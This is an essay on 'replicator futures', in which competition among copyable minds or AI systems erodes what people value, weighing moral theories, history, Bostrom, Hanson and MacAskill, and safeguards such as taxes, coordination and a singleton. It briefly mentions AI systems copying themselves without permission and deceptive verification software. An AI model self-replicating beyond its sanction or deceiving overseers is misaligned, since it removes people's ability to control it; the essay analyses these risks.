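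In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, but that new products kept appearing. Anthropic, for example, released two models in the next four weeks. These releases don't prove that the endorsements were empty, because Amodei had asked for slower progress in capabilities, and one of the two was a small model that appealed mainly because of its price.

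Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat an agreement between rivals to delay new models as an illegal restriction of output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the companies might need the government to take part in the agreement or Congress to pass a new law.

On 30 November Anthropic unilaterally postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

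Investors did not punish Anthropic immediately. UA.News' Chinese edition reports that its shares rose 16% that day, although a broker recommended them and they joined a major stock index the same day. Six weeks is a short delay, and a company that believes it is ahead can wait that long without breaking February's rule. A better test would be a delay long enough for a rival to overtake the company.

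The laboratories doubt that voluntary restraint would last. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that everyone complied. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. They also wanted common rules, because otherwise cautious companies would lose to reckless ones. They did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would receive fewer orders if fewer new models were built, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

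Amodei's proposals would also lengthen the time between generations of AI. For about the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one, except for limited safety work. The 104 generations that took four days at one hour each would take at least 25 years at 90 days each, giving testers far more time to notice a spreading trait. But the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and a waiting period would not slow a system that was already copying itself without permission.

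## Which features make a replicator future bad

Delaying a model or limiting how fast AI systems copy themselves has drawbacks, so it is worth doing only if competition would otherwise lead somewhere bad. The cases so far differ in what, if anything, is bad about them. Nobody regrets that Spiegelman's RNA lost genes. Bostrom's outsourcers lose consciousness, while his drudges stay conscious but lose nearly everything they enjoyed. Gómez-Emilsson's indifferent agents might fill the universe with bliss or with misery. The main risk in the race for galaxies is waste. Crawford's fanatics get the future they wanted, whereas companies competing over AI may end up in a world that none of them would have chosen. To find out which of these features matter, we can imagine futures that each have only one of them and are otherwise as good as possible.

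Whether a replicator future would be bad depends on what makes lives and worlds go well. Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Preference theorists count whether individuals get what they want. Objective-goods theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and the strictest imply that no amount of happiness makes up for severe suffering.

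A future can also be bad in two senses. It can be worse than nothing, or good but far below what was possible. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for a permanent and drastic loss of potential through competition, which covers both. Assadi points out that value erosion can happen without the future's value falling to zero. Bostrom applies the same standard to what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake. He would call it a disaster if fitness-maximisers took everything else, even if eudaemonic agents survived forever in undiminished numbers, because those resources could have gone to something more meaningful. Someone who judges a world only by how its inhabitants fare would not call this a disaster.

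### One feature at a time

Suppose people vote to leave everything to unconscious machines and then die peacefully after long lives. The machines build, trade and explore for billions of years and waste nothing. For a hedonist, this future is worth zero from then on. It is also worth zero on a suffering-focused view, which might make it preferable to a future with both joy and agony. Preference theorists have to decide whether the goals of a machine that feels nothing count as preferences. Only objective-goods theorists are likely to find much value in it. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could see either. Bostrom disagrees, at least about societies like this one, which he calls uninhabited.

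He thinks unconscious replicators do harm by taking the place of conscious beings, but he allows that they could also help. Suppose eudaemonic agents own all of an economy of size 100, and robots that feel nothing expand it to 1,000 but keep 80% for themselves. The eudaemonic agents' share falls to a fifth, but they now have 200, twice as much as before.

Suppose everyone is conscious and miserable in a future that is otherwise varied and careful with resources. Of all the features, this misery gives the strongest reason to think a future would be worse than an empty universe. Theories still disagree about futures that mix pleasure and suffering. If pleasant computing outweighed unpleasant computing in Gómez-Emilsson's mixed world, a hedonist who adds up experiences would accept that world, but someone with a strict suffering-focused view would reject it. Selection could also produce workers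 who are in constant pain and still want, all things considered, to go on working. This is a problem for preference theories, because the workers would be getting what they most wanted, yet it is hard to believe that their lives would be good.

A pleasant but monotonous future divides theories of well-being most sharply. Suppose the em Alexander imagined, which can think only of its task, felt intense pleasure all its life. It couldn't be bored, because boredom is unpleasant. A hedonist has to rate this life as highly as any other that is equally pleasant. Preference theorists agree, provided the em wants nothing else. Objective-goods theorists think this life lacks most of what makes a life worth having, and Bostrom and Alexander roughly share that view.

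Monotony can also occur across lives. A trillion copies of one person could all live the same week, full of friends and discoveries, and none of them would notice anything missing. A hedonist would normally count the good in all trillion weeks, although some philosophers doubt that exact duplicates of an experience add anything. Someone who wants the universe to contain many different good things would feel that most of the universe had been wasted.

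Waste in the literal sense is bad only by comparison with what the same resources could have done. Suppose two civilisations of happy people use up a quarter of all resources racing each other, as in Wei Dai's game, and then live well on the rest. The race reduces the total amount of good by about a quarter but leaves the average unchanged, so whether it is a loss depends on which of the two matters. On a suffering-focused view, the reduction might even be welcome if the missing people would have suffered at all.

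It is harder to isolate whether the agents' motives themselves make a replicator future bad. In the luckiest world Gómez-Emilsson describes, the most efficient minds all happen to be blissful, though nobody in power cares whether they are. A hedonist would call that world excellent. For the hedonist, the indifference does no harm while the bliss lasts, and it matters only because the bliss would end as soon as something less pleasant proved more efficient.

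A world of pure replicators might do rather badly even by a preference theory that accepts their one desire without question. Replicators want copies and make them, but they can't all have as many as they want, whereas musicians could all have music at the same time. In a full world, as at Hanson's frontier, each replicator leaves one surviving copy on average, however many it wants. If each wants two, the population gets half of what it wants, and better technology won't change this once resources stop growing.

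Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicted that, with enough further evolution, our descendants would know directly that they simply value having more descendants. They might still please a crowd or obey a government, if these decided who could reproduce, but as a means to having more descendants. Hanson called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

Hanson later partly changed his mind. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who has to make a good impression and doesn't need to know the real plan. So a descendant might sincerely believe that it valued friendship while another part of its mind kept track of its evolutionary interests. Hanson thinks human minds already work roughly like this. If he is right, our own lives show that a hidden interest in descendants is not enough to spoil a life.

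The remaining case is a wonderful future that nobody chose. Hedonists and people with suffering-focused views would not object to it. A preference theorist would object only if the wishes of earlier generations still count after their deaths. Some objective-goods theorists might consider self-government good in itself, and so see a real but limited loss.

| Feature on its own | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective goods | Suffering-focused views |
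|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is conscious | Zero | Zero, unless unfelt goals count | Perhaps some value | Nothing to object to |
| Conscious minds suffer | Worse than nothing | Usually bad | Bad | Worst of all |
| Pleasant but monotonous | Good | Good, if they want nothing else | Poor | Nothing to object to |
| Resources wasted | Below what was possible | Below what was possible | Below what was possible | No loss, perhaps a gain |
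| Nobody chose it | Irrelevant | Bad only if past wishes count | Perhaps some loss | Irrelevant |
| Agents care only about copying | Irrelevant in itself | Doubtful, since their wants conflict | Poor | Irrelevant in itself |

Few of these verdicts hold on every theory, so how bad a replicator future looks depends a good deal on who is judging. There seems to be no survey of public opinion on replicator futures. When Bostrom writes that "most of us" would value an alien mind only if it could be conscious, he is reporting his own judgement and guessing that others share it. The guess is plausible, but the claim that many people would hate a replicator future is based on what a few writers have said, most of whom have spent years thinking about the subject.

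### The spread of farming

We can use history to test whether it matters that nobody chose an outcome. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one where competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and he deliberately leaves open whether the result is good or bad. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied counts as chosen. So does a world with plenty of competition, if somebody set up that competition for a purpose, as with elections. His main historical example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming.

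In Assadi's account, farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger. When growing populations fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Assadi presents this as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, not as settled fact. Nobody could have stopped the process, because Stone Age people had no way to make an agreement across continents. He thinks most of them would have rejected the destruction of their way of life if they had had a choice.

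They would have had good reason. Assadi says that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, citing anthropologists' reviews from 1995 and 2009. Jared Diamond, who wrote a popular account of the switch to farming, called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to calling it a mistake, because a mistake needs someone to make it and nobody chose farming for humanity.

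Skeletons are the main evidence about health in this period, but they are hard to interpret. An illness takes time to mark a bone, so someone who dies of it quickly may leave a healthy-looking skeleton. More damaged bones could therefore partly mean that more people lived long enough with an illness for it to show. Still, the example works even if early farmers were only slightly worse off, because farming could spread by supporting more people on the same land, whether or not it made them healthier.

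The shift to farming was unchosen and brought serious harm, but much later it also brought great benefits. Farming societies developed cities and writing, and eventually science and industry. Assadi observes that most people alive today are wealthy, long-lived, literate and free of infectious disease compared with nearly everyone who has ever lived. Foragers were never numerous or settled enough to build hospitals and universities.

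Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, but the large improvements in health and income came mostly in the last 200, so most people gained little for about 98% of the farming era. The people who bore the losses were not the ones who later benefited. Whether farming was bad in the meantime depends again on the moral theory. If it supported ten times as many people, each half as well off, it made total welfare five times as high but halved average welfare.

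The farming example is only partly encouraging about replicator futures. Farming changed how people lived far more than it changed what they could enjoy. When a surplus finally arrived, the descendants of early farmers still liked music, conversation and rest, and could use the surplus to enjoy them. But selection among minds that can be copied and edited could remove those tastes before any surplus came. Later technological revolutions also freed farmers from the conditions that farming had created. Assadi suggests that if technology eventually stops advancing, whatever is advantageous at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

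Another reason for caution is that the people who now judge farming are its products. Foragers who lost their land have left few descendants to give their side. Pure replicators would probably also approve of having replaced us, but their approval would be poor evidence that the change was good.

Some foragers did escape. Assadi mentions the Andamanese, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. Their islands in the Indian Ocean were out of reach until ships improved. A barrier that competitors can't cross protects a way of life without any agreement, but the islanders did nothing to create theirs, and it was temporary.

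### "Meditations on Moloch"

Farming is also one of the examples in Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), probably the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. The title comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, represents the cruelty of civilisation. Alexander uses the name for competition that makes people give up things they value even though nobody wants the result.

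Alexander imagines rats arriving on an empty island, where they live in comfort and make art until food runs short. Art then disappears, because sects that give it up to look for food lose fewer members. He generalises that whenever someone can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, their rivals have to do the same or lose. Afterwards everyone is in the same relative position as before, but without the thing they sacrificed.

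Alexander gives four reasons why the world hasn't yet become as bad as this suggests: spare resources, physical limits on how far anyone can push people, competition that rewards satisfying customers and voters, and coordination. For example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't sell bad coffee or pay so little that nobody will work there. But it might use a pesticide that poisons customers without their knowledge. It could also cut wages if a baby boom left five people competing for each job, or dismiss all its workers if someone invented a robot that picked coffee. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these protections. He thinks people might eventually give up even consciousness, a possibility he takes from Bostrom.

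The essay had some influence on researchers. A post called *Moloch* urged everyone to read it and said the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, might research the idea. Assadi lists the essay among the relatively few works that consider evolutionary futures at length.

The essay's examples are bad for different reasons. In one, every citizen of a country has to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate the system and would leave it if they could do so together. Hedonists, preference theorists and everyone else can agree that this is terrible. In the island example, by contrast, the rats that survive after enough generations have never known art and may not want it. By their own standards, none of them is trapped, and a preference theorist who counts only the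 preferences of the rats alive at the time will find nothing wrong except hunger.

Pure replicators would resemble those later rats. The complaint that everybody hates the outcome would no longer apply, because those who hated it would be gone. On some theories this makes the outcome less bad, but it would also make the outcome harder to undo, since no one left would have a reason to try.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, calls him too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish. It suggests that if they are only 95% selfish, niceness can win. This is a fair point about many of his examples from present-day life, since people who care a little about others can shun cheats or vote for laws that bind everyone without making a large sacrifice. It has less force over the long run. If the unselfish 5% went to things that brought no return, then under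 the replicator equation people who behaved this way would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 184 generations. For humans that is some 4,600 years, but minds that copied themselves every hour would take about eight days.

### Trusting evolution's record

A defender of competition can reply that selection produced everything the pessimists want to protect. Evolution began with molecules that felt nothing and, without anyone planning it, produced animals that love their young, enjoy play and wonder about the stars. That record is arguably a reason to put some trust in the process, and those who expect it to start destroying what is valuable need to explain why.

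Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view and thinks the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because only planets where evolution succeeded have observers. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began before producing intelligent observers, those on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress. They would see the same history if life nearly always succeeded, so they can't tell from it which kind of universe they live in. Some philosophers would object that we are more likely to exist in a universe with more observers, which would favour the optimistic hypothesis, but this reasoning is controversial.

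Bostrom's reply covers only the steps that observers need. People could have asked these questions without vaccines, widespread literacy or the end of most famines, so the selection effect does not rule out the progress of recent centuries as evidence. Against that evidence, he argues that even an inevitable trend may not continue, because the conditions that made minds and play useful could change.

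Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, make a more modern case for trusting the historical record, based on markets and democracy. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw that industry would push wages down and concentrate capital, but wrongly concluded that crisis was inevitable. Wages are now far higher than in his time. Property rights encouraged growth, and democracies built welfare states for people growth would have left behind. No one could have predicted the details, such as that someone who would have mined coal in the nineteenth century might be an ultrasound technician in the twentieth. They think the same institutions, if updated, can steer a civilisation that has spread across space, and that writers on the far future exaggerate how likely bad outcomes are.

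The disagreement is about likelihood, since Goldstein and Salib don't claim that a world of pure replicators would be fine, and they accept that the easy copying of AI voters could break a democracy that failed to adapt. Assadi argues that the last two centuries may be a poor guide, because technology changed so quickly that selection had little time to favour the most competitive institutions at any one stage, and such rapid change may not last.

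Markets also favor the preferences of those with money to spend. Goldstein and Salib note that the standard theorems about efficient markets concern preferences, while hedonists care about pleasure and pain. If pure replicators owned most of the wealth, an efficient market would be very good at making replicators.

Bostrom adds that people who value eudaemonic agents may fail to pay for them. If a million people all want such agents to exist in the far future, each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference and may spend the money on something else. Goldstein and Salib emphasise that democracies exist partly to solve such problems through taxes. However, the tax has to cover everyone who competes.

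### Accepting descendants unlike us

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that future AI systems will be our descendants, and that fearing them as if they were invading aliens is an evolutionary mistake. This defence doesn't depend on institutions keeping things as they are. Natural selection generally favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones. Hanson counts culture among our "genes", and says we are already giving AI systems our tendencies towards laughter, love, friendship, art and law, which they will pass on to the systems they build. He compares people who want to stop this to someone who would ban leaving Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber those who stayed.

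Every generation has had successors with strange values, and few of us wish that a medieval generation had been able to fix its values permanently. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, they argue that nobody can predict what a powerful AI will want from how it was trained, and that happy or valuable minds are rare among possible minds. He replies that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who changed through selection or training, including biological ones. When some people objected that AI would change faster, he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than how much the minds involved experience.

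This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that all change destroys value, but the worry about replicators is specifically about change towards whatever gets copied. A person could welcome descendants who had come to new values through experience and argument, yet regret descendants who had lost the capacity for friendship because it used too much processing power. Descendants would keep the tendencies Hanson lists only as long as these helped them replicate, and his own 2021 prediction implies that selection would turn these tendencies into means to replication.

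Much then depends on how common happiness is among minds in general. Hanson says only that he thinks it is probably common. Two readers of the essay disagreed in an exchange that bears on how much anyone could know about this in advance. Falk Lieder argued that our taste for ice cream was predictable, because brains recognise useful food by a few simple features, which something new can match. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries this way. If Grunewald is right, selection for copying can lead to activities that look nothing like copying, and forecasts of endless drab work are about as unreliable as forecasts of happy workers.

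Hanson may also be less accepting of descendants who differ from us than he sounds. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* remarks that he seems more worried about alien values when discussing a world dominated by the Amish and Orthodox Jews, who have many children, than when discussing AI. Someone who thinks descendants should be free to have different values ought to be at least as relaxed about human descendants as about AI.

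Hanson's position rests partly on his view that preventing a replicator future isn't worth what it would require. In *On Evolved Values*, he says the only way to avoid descendants who value reproduction above all is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. This would need a strong government over the whole civilisation, would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens, and would risk slow decay. On the podcast The Trajectory, he has also warned that cultural drift is likely to end with a more adaptive successor replacing the present world order. A person could agree with him on both points and still regard a replicator future as a great loss, even if preventing it would be worse.

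### Fitness and worth

The philosopher Nick Land welcomes the process itself. According to Alexander's Moloch essay, Land thinks people should submit to "Gnon", his reversed acronym for "Nature or Nature's God". Gnon stands for the fact that actions have consequences whatever anyone wishes, so societies that ignore this decline and fall. The strongest version of this view is that values which lose every contest cannot be worth building a civilisation on, and that the growth of intelligence matters more than human goals. Alexander thinks Land overlooks the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If that is true, greater intelligence need not bring better goals.

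The effective accelerationists, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found in 2022, base a similar outlook on thermodynamics. They argue that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should speed up this growth in energy use. They claim no particular loyalty to biological life, though some hope to spread consciousness to other stars. The thermodynamic argument does not support that hope, because an unconscious factory can use as much energy as a city full of people.

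Bostrom had already argued against the idea that fitter agents deserve the world's resources. If a plague killed every mammal, he argues, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good. He suspects that few people would defend the idea openly, and that it survives in vaguer forms, such as respect for the natural order. The example refutes the view that success proves worth. It doesn't refute someone who values intelligence or complexity, since a plague has little of either, or Hanson, who expects the winners to enjoy their lives.

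The chemist Michael Mautner comes closest to valuing replication for its own sake. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), he argues that all living things behave as if their purpose were to survive and multiply. If something behaves in every observable way as though it had a purpose, he says, we may treat it as having one. He concludes that humans, who share this purpose, ought to protect and spread life. He measures success in kilograms of living matter multiplied by the years it exists. The carbon-rich asteroids of the solar system could support 6 × 10²⁰ kg of life, enough for about six thousand trillion people, which is nearly a million times as many as were alive when he wrote. Sustained for the Sun's remaining five billion years, that mass comes to 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years.

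Mautner's argument is weakest where it moves from what organisms do to what people ought to do, and he concedes that all ethics are subjective. By his own measure, Bostrom's plague would also be a very small loss, because the mammals it kills make up less than a thousandth of the living matter on Earth. He could still object to the plague because he also values conscious life, diversity and beings able to carry life to other planets, but a measure of mass doesn't include these values.

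Mautner bases his ethics on replication, but he values only organic life, in which genes code for proteins that help to copy the genes. He would therefore reject most of the replicators in the earlier cases. Spiegelman's RNA, which lost its genes, would not qualify, and neither would an em, an interstellar probe or an AI system, however happy. If robots replaced humans and other organisms, he would say that life had ended, so he wants biological brains to stay in control.

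Mautner wants to send microbes to a few hundred young solar systems, perhaps with hardy spores and the cysts of microscopic animals to give evolution a start. The philosopher Oskari Sivula thinks that seeding planets might be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on which theory of value is correct and on whether life is already common in our part of the galaxy. On a suffering-focused view, the danger is that the seeding would succeed and evolution would go as it has on Earth. Hundreds of worlds would then fill with animals that starve, fall ill and eat one another, many light-years from anyone who could help.

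## Weighing a replicator future against other outcomes

Someone who thinks a replicator future would be bad still has to decide how much to give up to avoid one. A world government might prevent such a future but could turn into a tyranny, and the effort used to prevent it could have gone into preventing extinction. To compare these outcomes, we need to value them all on one scale.

### Extinction at 0, the best feasible future at 1

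*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

You can find the values in between by considering gambles. A future is worth 0.3 to you if you would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 30% chance of the best feasible future with a 70% chance of extinction. Futures you consider worse than extinction have negative values. If you would be indifferent between extinction and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of the best feasible future and a five-in-six chance of a terrible one, the terrible future is worth −0.2 to you, because 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × (−0.2) = 0.

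Let r be the value of a future that pure replicators dominate, m the value of an ordinary chosen future, in which people decide their civilisation's direction but make plenty of mistakes, and t the value of a lasting tyranny. Nobody has measured any of these, so the figures below are illustrative. I take m to be 0.3 unless I say otherwise. The value r could be negative if the replicators suffer, zero if they feel nothing, or positive if they enjoy some of what they do.

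### What a usable judgement has to specify

Weighing a replicator future against another outcome requires specifying what the other outcome is, what share of resources the replicators hold, how much value they produce per unit of resources, and how long their dominance lasts. Without these details, the claim that a replicator future would be a catastrophe is too vague to support a comparison.

If value is proportional to resources, the middle two combine in a simple way:

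r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the replicators' share of resources, a is the value per unit of what they do, and b is the value per unit of what everyone else does, on a scale where the best use of a unit counts as 1. Suppose replicators hold 99% and everyone else uses resources as well as people in the ordinary chosen future would, so that b is 0.3. If the replicators enjoy their activities a little and a is 0.1, r is about 0.1. If they feel nothing, r is 0.003. If they suffer and a is −0.2, r is about −0.2. But if Shulman is right that patient colonists can keep up with Locusts, s might be only a half, and r would then be 0.15 even if the Locusts felt nothing.

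These figures assume that the replicators dominate permanently. If unfeeling replicators used up the first tenth of all resources and an ordinary chosen future followed, the whole future would be worth about 0.27. However, as Assadi points out, competitors who later stopped competing and chose a future together would choose it with whatever values competition had left them.

The size of the loss also depends on the benchmark. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and an ordinary chosen future is worth 0.3, a replicator future worth 0.1 falls 0.9 short of the best, but only 0.2 of that is a loss from competition. Dafoe's term "value erosion" covers a loss of this kind if it is drastic and permanent, but people can disagree about what counts as drastic. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts it as an existential catastrophe if evolution permanently wears away everything of value.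 The replicator future in this example is harder to classify because it keeps a third of the ordinary future's value.

Whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe matters if people follow the rule Bostrom calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. Under this rule, a future worth 0.1 is either a catastrophe or an acceptable outcome. Forethought rejects the rule partly because several groups might divide the future's resources among themselves, and the future could then have almost any value, depending on how much each group holds.

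### Dying out and losing share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways replicators could outcompete eudaemonic agents. The replicators might gradually take the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents died out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. He doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever.

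How much worse it is for eudaemonic agents to die out than for their share of resources to shrink depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose they keep 1% of all resources and the replicators' activities are worth nothing. If value is proportional to resources, 1% of the value survives. If value grows with the square root of resources, 10% survives, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. To preserve half the value, the eudaemonic agents would need half the resources in the first case and a quarter in the second.

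Some people think value levels off much sooner. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. If that is already close to the best possible future, eudaemonic agents could lose nearly everything else and still preserve most of the value, so dying out would be far worse than losing share. If value is instead proportional to resources, the same utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best possible future, because it uses only one of the roughly 10²² star systems that Forethought estimates are within reach.

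Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that value levels off in this way. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the value humanity adds would again be proportional to its resources.

The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. If good and bad things level off separately and carry equal weight, one solar system full of misery could cancel at least half of the maximum value that all the others could contain. A happy remnant would then preserve little of the future's value unless the replicators hardly suffered. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, that one solar system of misery would matter much less. But then, strangely, adding one happy solar system to a future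 with a million galaxies of good and a million of bad would turn it from worthless to mostly great.

### How good the alternative would be

Replicators can destroy only as much value as the future would otherwise have had. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, MacAskill argues that this might not be very much. He separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, and argues that there is more room to improve Flourishing than Surviving.

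*No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of possible futures are close to the best. Most societies since the invention of farming have had slavery, the subjugation of women or some other moral catastrophe, often without recognising it as one. A rich and free civilisation could likewise lose most of its potential value by mistreating digital minds, misjudging what makes a life go well or letting whoever arrives first take the resources of space.

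Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while the top 0.1% score 0.48 or more. So even a future in the top quarter may have only about 7% of the value of an excellent one. Bostrom's outsourcers would fit this model well, since their future might score highly on wealth, knowledge and size but have zero value overall because nobody was conscious.

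The model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. With ten factors, the expected value of the future would be below 0.001, and nobody knows how many factors there are. If the future's value were the average of the factors instead of their product, its expected value would be 0.5 for any number of them. No factor can be negative, so the model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, such as a world of suffering replicators.

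A near-best future could be likely even if very few possible futures are that good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, people might aim for the best future once they knew what it was, or groups with different ideals might reach something close to it by bargaining.

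The essay gives two reasons to doubt that people will converge on the right values. First, people who disagree about what ultimately matters can all want health and wealth now, because these help with almost any goal, but they may want very different things once they have plenty of both. Second, past moral progress may have happened partly because liberal societies did better economically, in which case good values spread, like the bird's song, because they were useful in competition. If so, that progress might not continue when human labour no longer has any economic value.

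MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. His estimate averages over all futures in which humanity survives, including any replicator futures, so it isn't an estimate of m. If the average were 0.075 and half of these futures belonged to unfeeling replicators, m would be about 0.15.

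Even if most futures fall far short, it may be hard to change that. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers Flourishing larger in scale and more neglected than Surviving, but probably less tractable. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he sees this lower tractability as the strongest argument against his position. He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future. Planning for viatopia also requires predicting a very unfamiliar world. For example, an early treaty on space might stop better-informed people from writing a better one later.

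### Changing who wins

Bostrom sees only two ways to keep competitors from replacing eudaemonic agents. People could prevent those competitors from arising, or change conditions so that eudaemonic agents do at least as well.

He thinks prevention would fail as a general strategy. Even with perfect copying, new types could arise when minds exchanged modules, enhanced themselves or learned. To prevent all of this, a society would have to ban experiments and stay almost completely static. Also, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Prevention could still help in specific cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

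A government could change the conditions by banning the outsourcing of mental functions, but it would lose the benefits where outsourcing is most productive. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. In the example of the copiers and musicians, even a small tax would work. Suppose the government takes 0.2% of the copiers' output and divides it equally among the musicians. The copiers' growth rate falls from 1 to 0.998. When musicians make up a fifth of the population, there are four copiers for each musician, so each musician gains 0.008 and also grows at 0.998. If the musicians' share falls below a fifth, each receives a larger subsidy and the share recovers. Doubling the tax would stabilise the musicians at two-fifths of the population.

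The musicians' admirers might be unable or unwilling to pay for them. Each would be tempted to leave the bill to others, and Bostrom gives two more reasons for doubt. First, powerful replicators might rob eudaemonic agents, either openly or by influencing laws, and even perfect property rights would not cover the unclaimed resources of space. Second, eudaemonic values might drift over many generations. He suggests that an emulated mind could guard against this by copying itself before any major change and authorising the copy to reverse the change if the copy disapproved.

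A tax also puts a country at a disadvantage. The population in the example grows at 0.998, while an untaxed country of copiers grows at 1. The taxed country would fall from 99% of the combined population to 1% in about 4,600 generations, or just over six months if a generation lasted an hour. It might abandon the subsidy sooner if it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside rivals to select against its policies.

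A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, an alliance of leading states or even a self-enforcing moral code. It could tolerate many replicators, including useful ones, as long as they didn't take over what eudaemonic agents needed. To keep control across space, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

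Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive a war if there were no singleton. The war would probably not set all eudaemonic agents against all replicators, so some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance. If technology let members commit permanently to the alliance, these agents would be safe from then on. But the alliance would then be a singleton, formed through a destructive war.

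### Three safeguards and a lower bound

Assadi is less sure that only a single power could prevent an evolutionary future. He names three things that could each prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence, which would let groups ignore their competitors.

A world government might form voluntarily if national elites gradually gave up power to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi notes that industrialization raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But if the country's output grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world's as Britain's did, its share would reach only about 76%. That might still be enough for conquest, unless weaker countries had nuclear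 weapons or another strong deterrent.

Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. States have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Coordinating replicators would be harder, because an agreement would have to cover agents that could multiply in hours or travel beyond anyone's reach.

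Technology might help by making promises easier to trust. Leaders could prove their intentions with reliable lie detectors, put large deposits at risk or jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce an agreement. But technology could also make cheating easier. Competitors in a 2015 programming contest wrote code that seemed to verify nuclear disarmament but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that advanced AI systems would favour openness over deception.

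The expansion of space might give defenders a lasting advantage, because it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Until then, groups that wanted to live differently would have to keep up with their rivals, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do.

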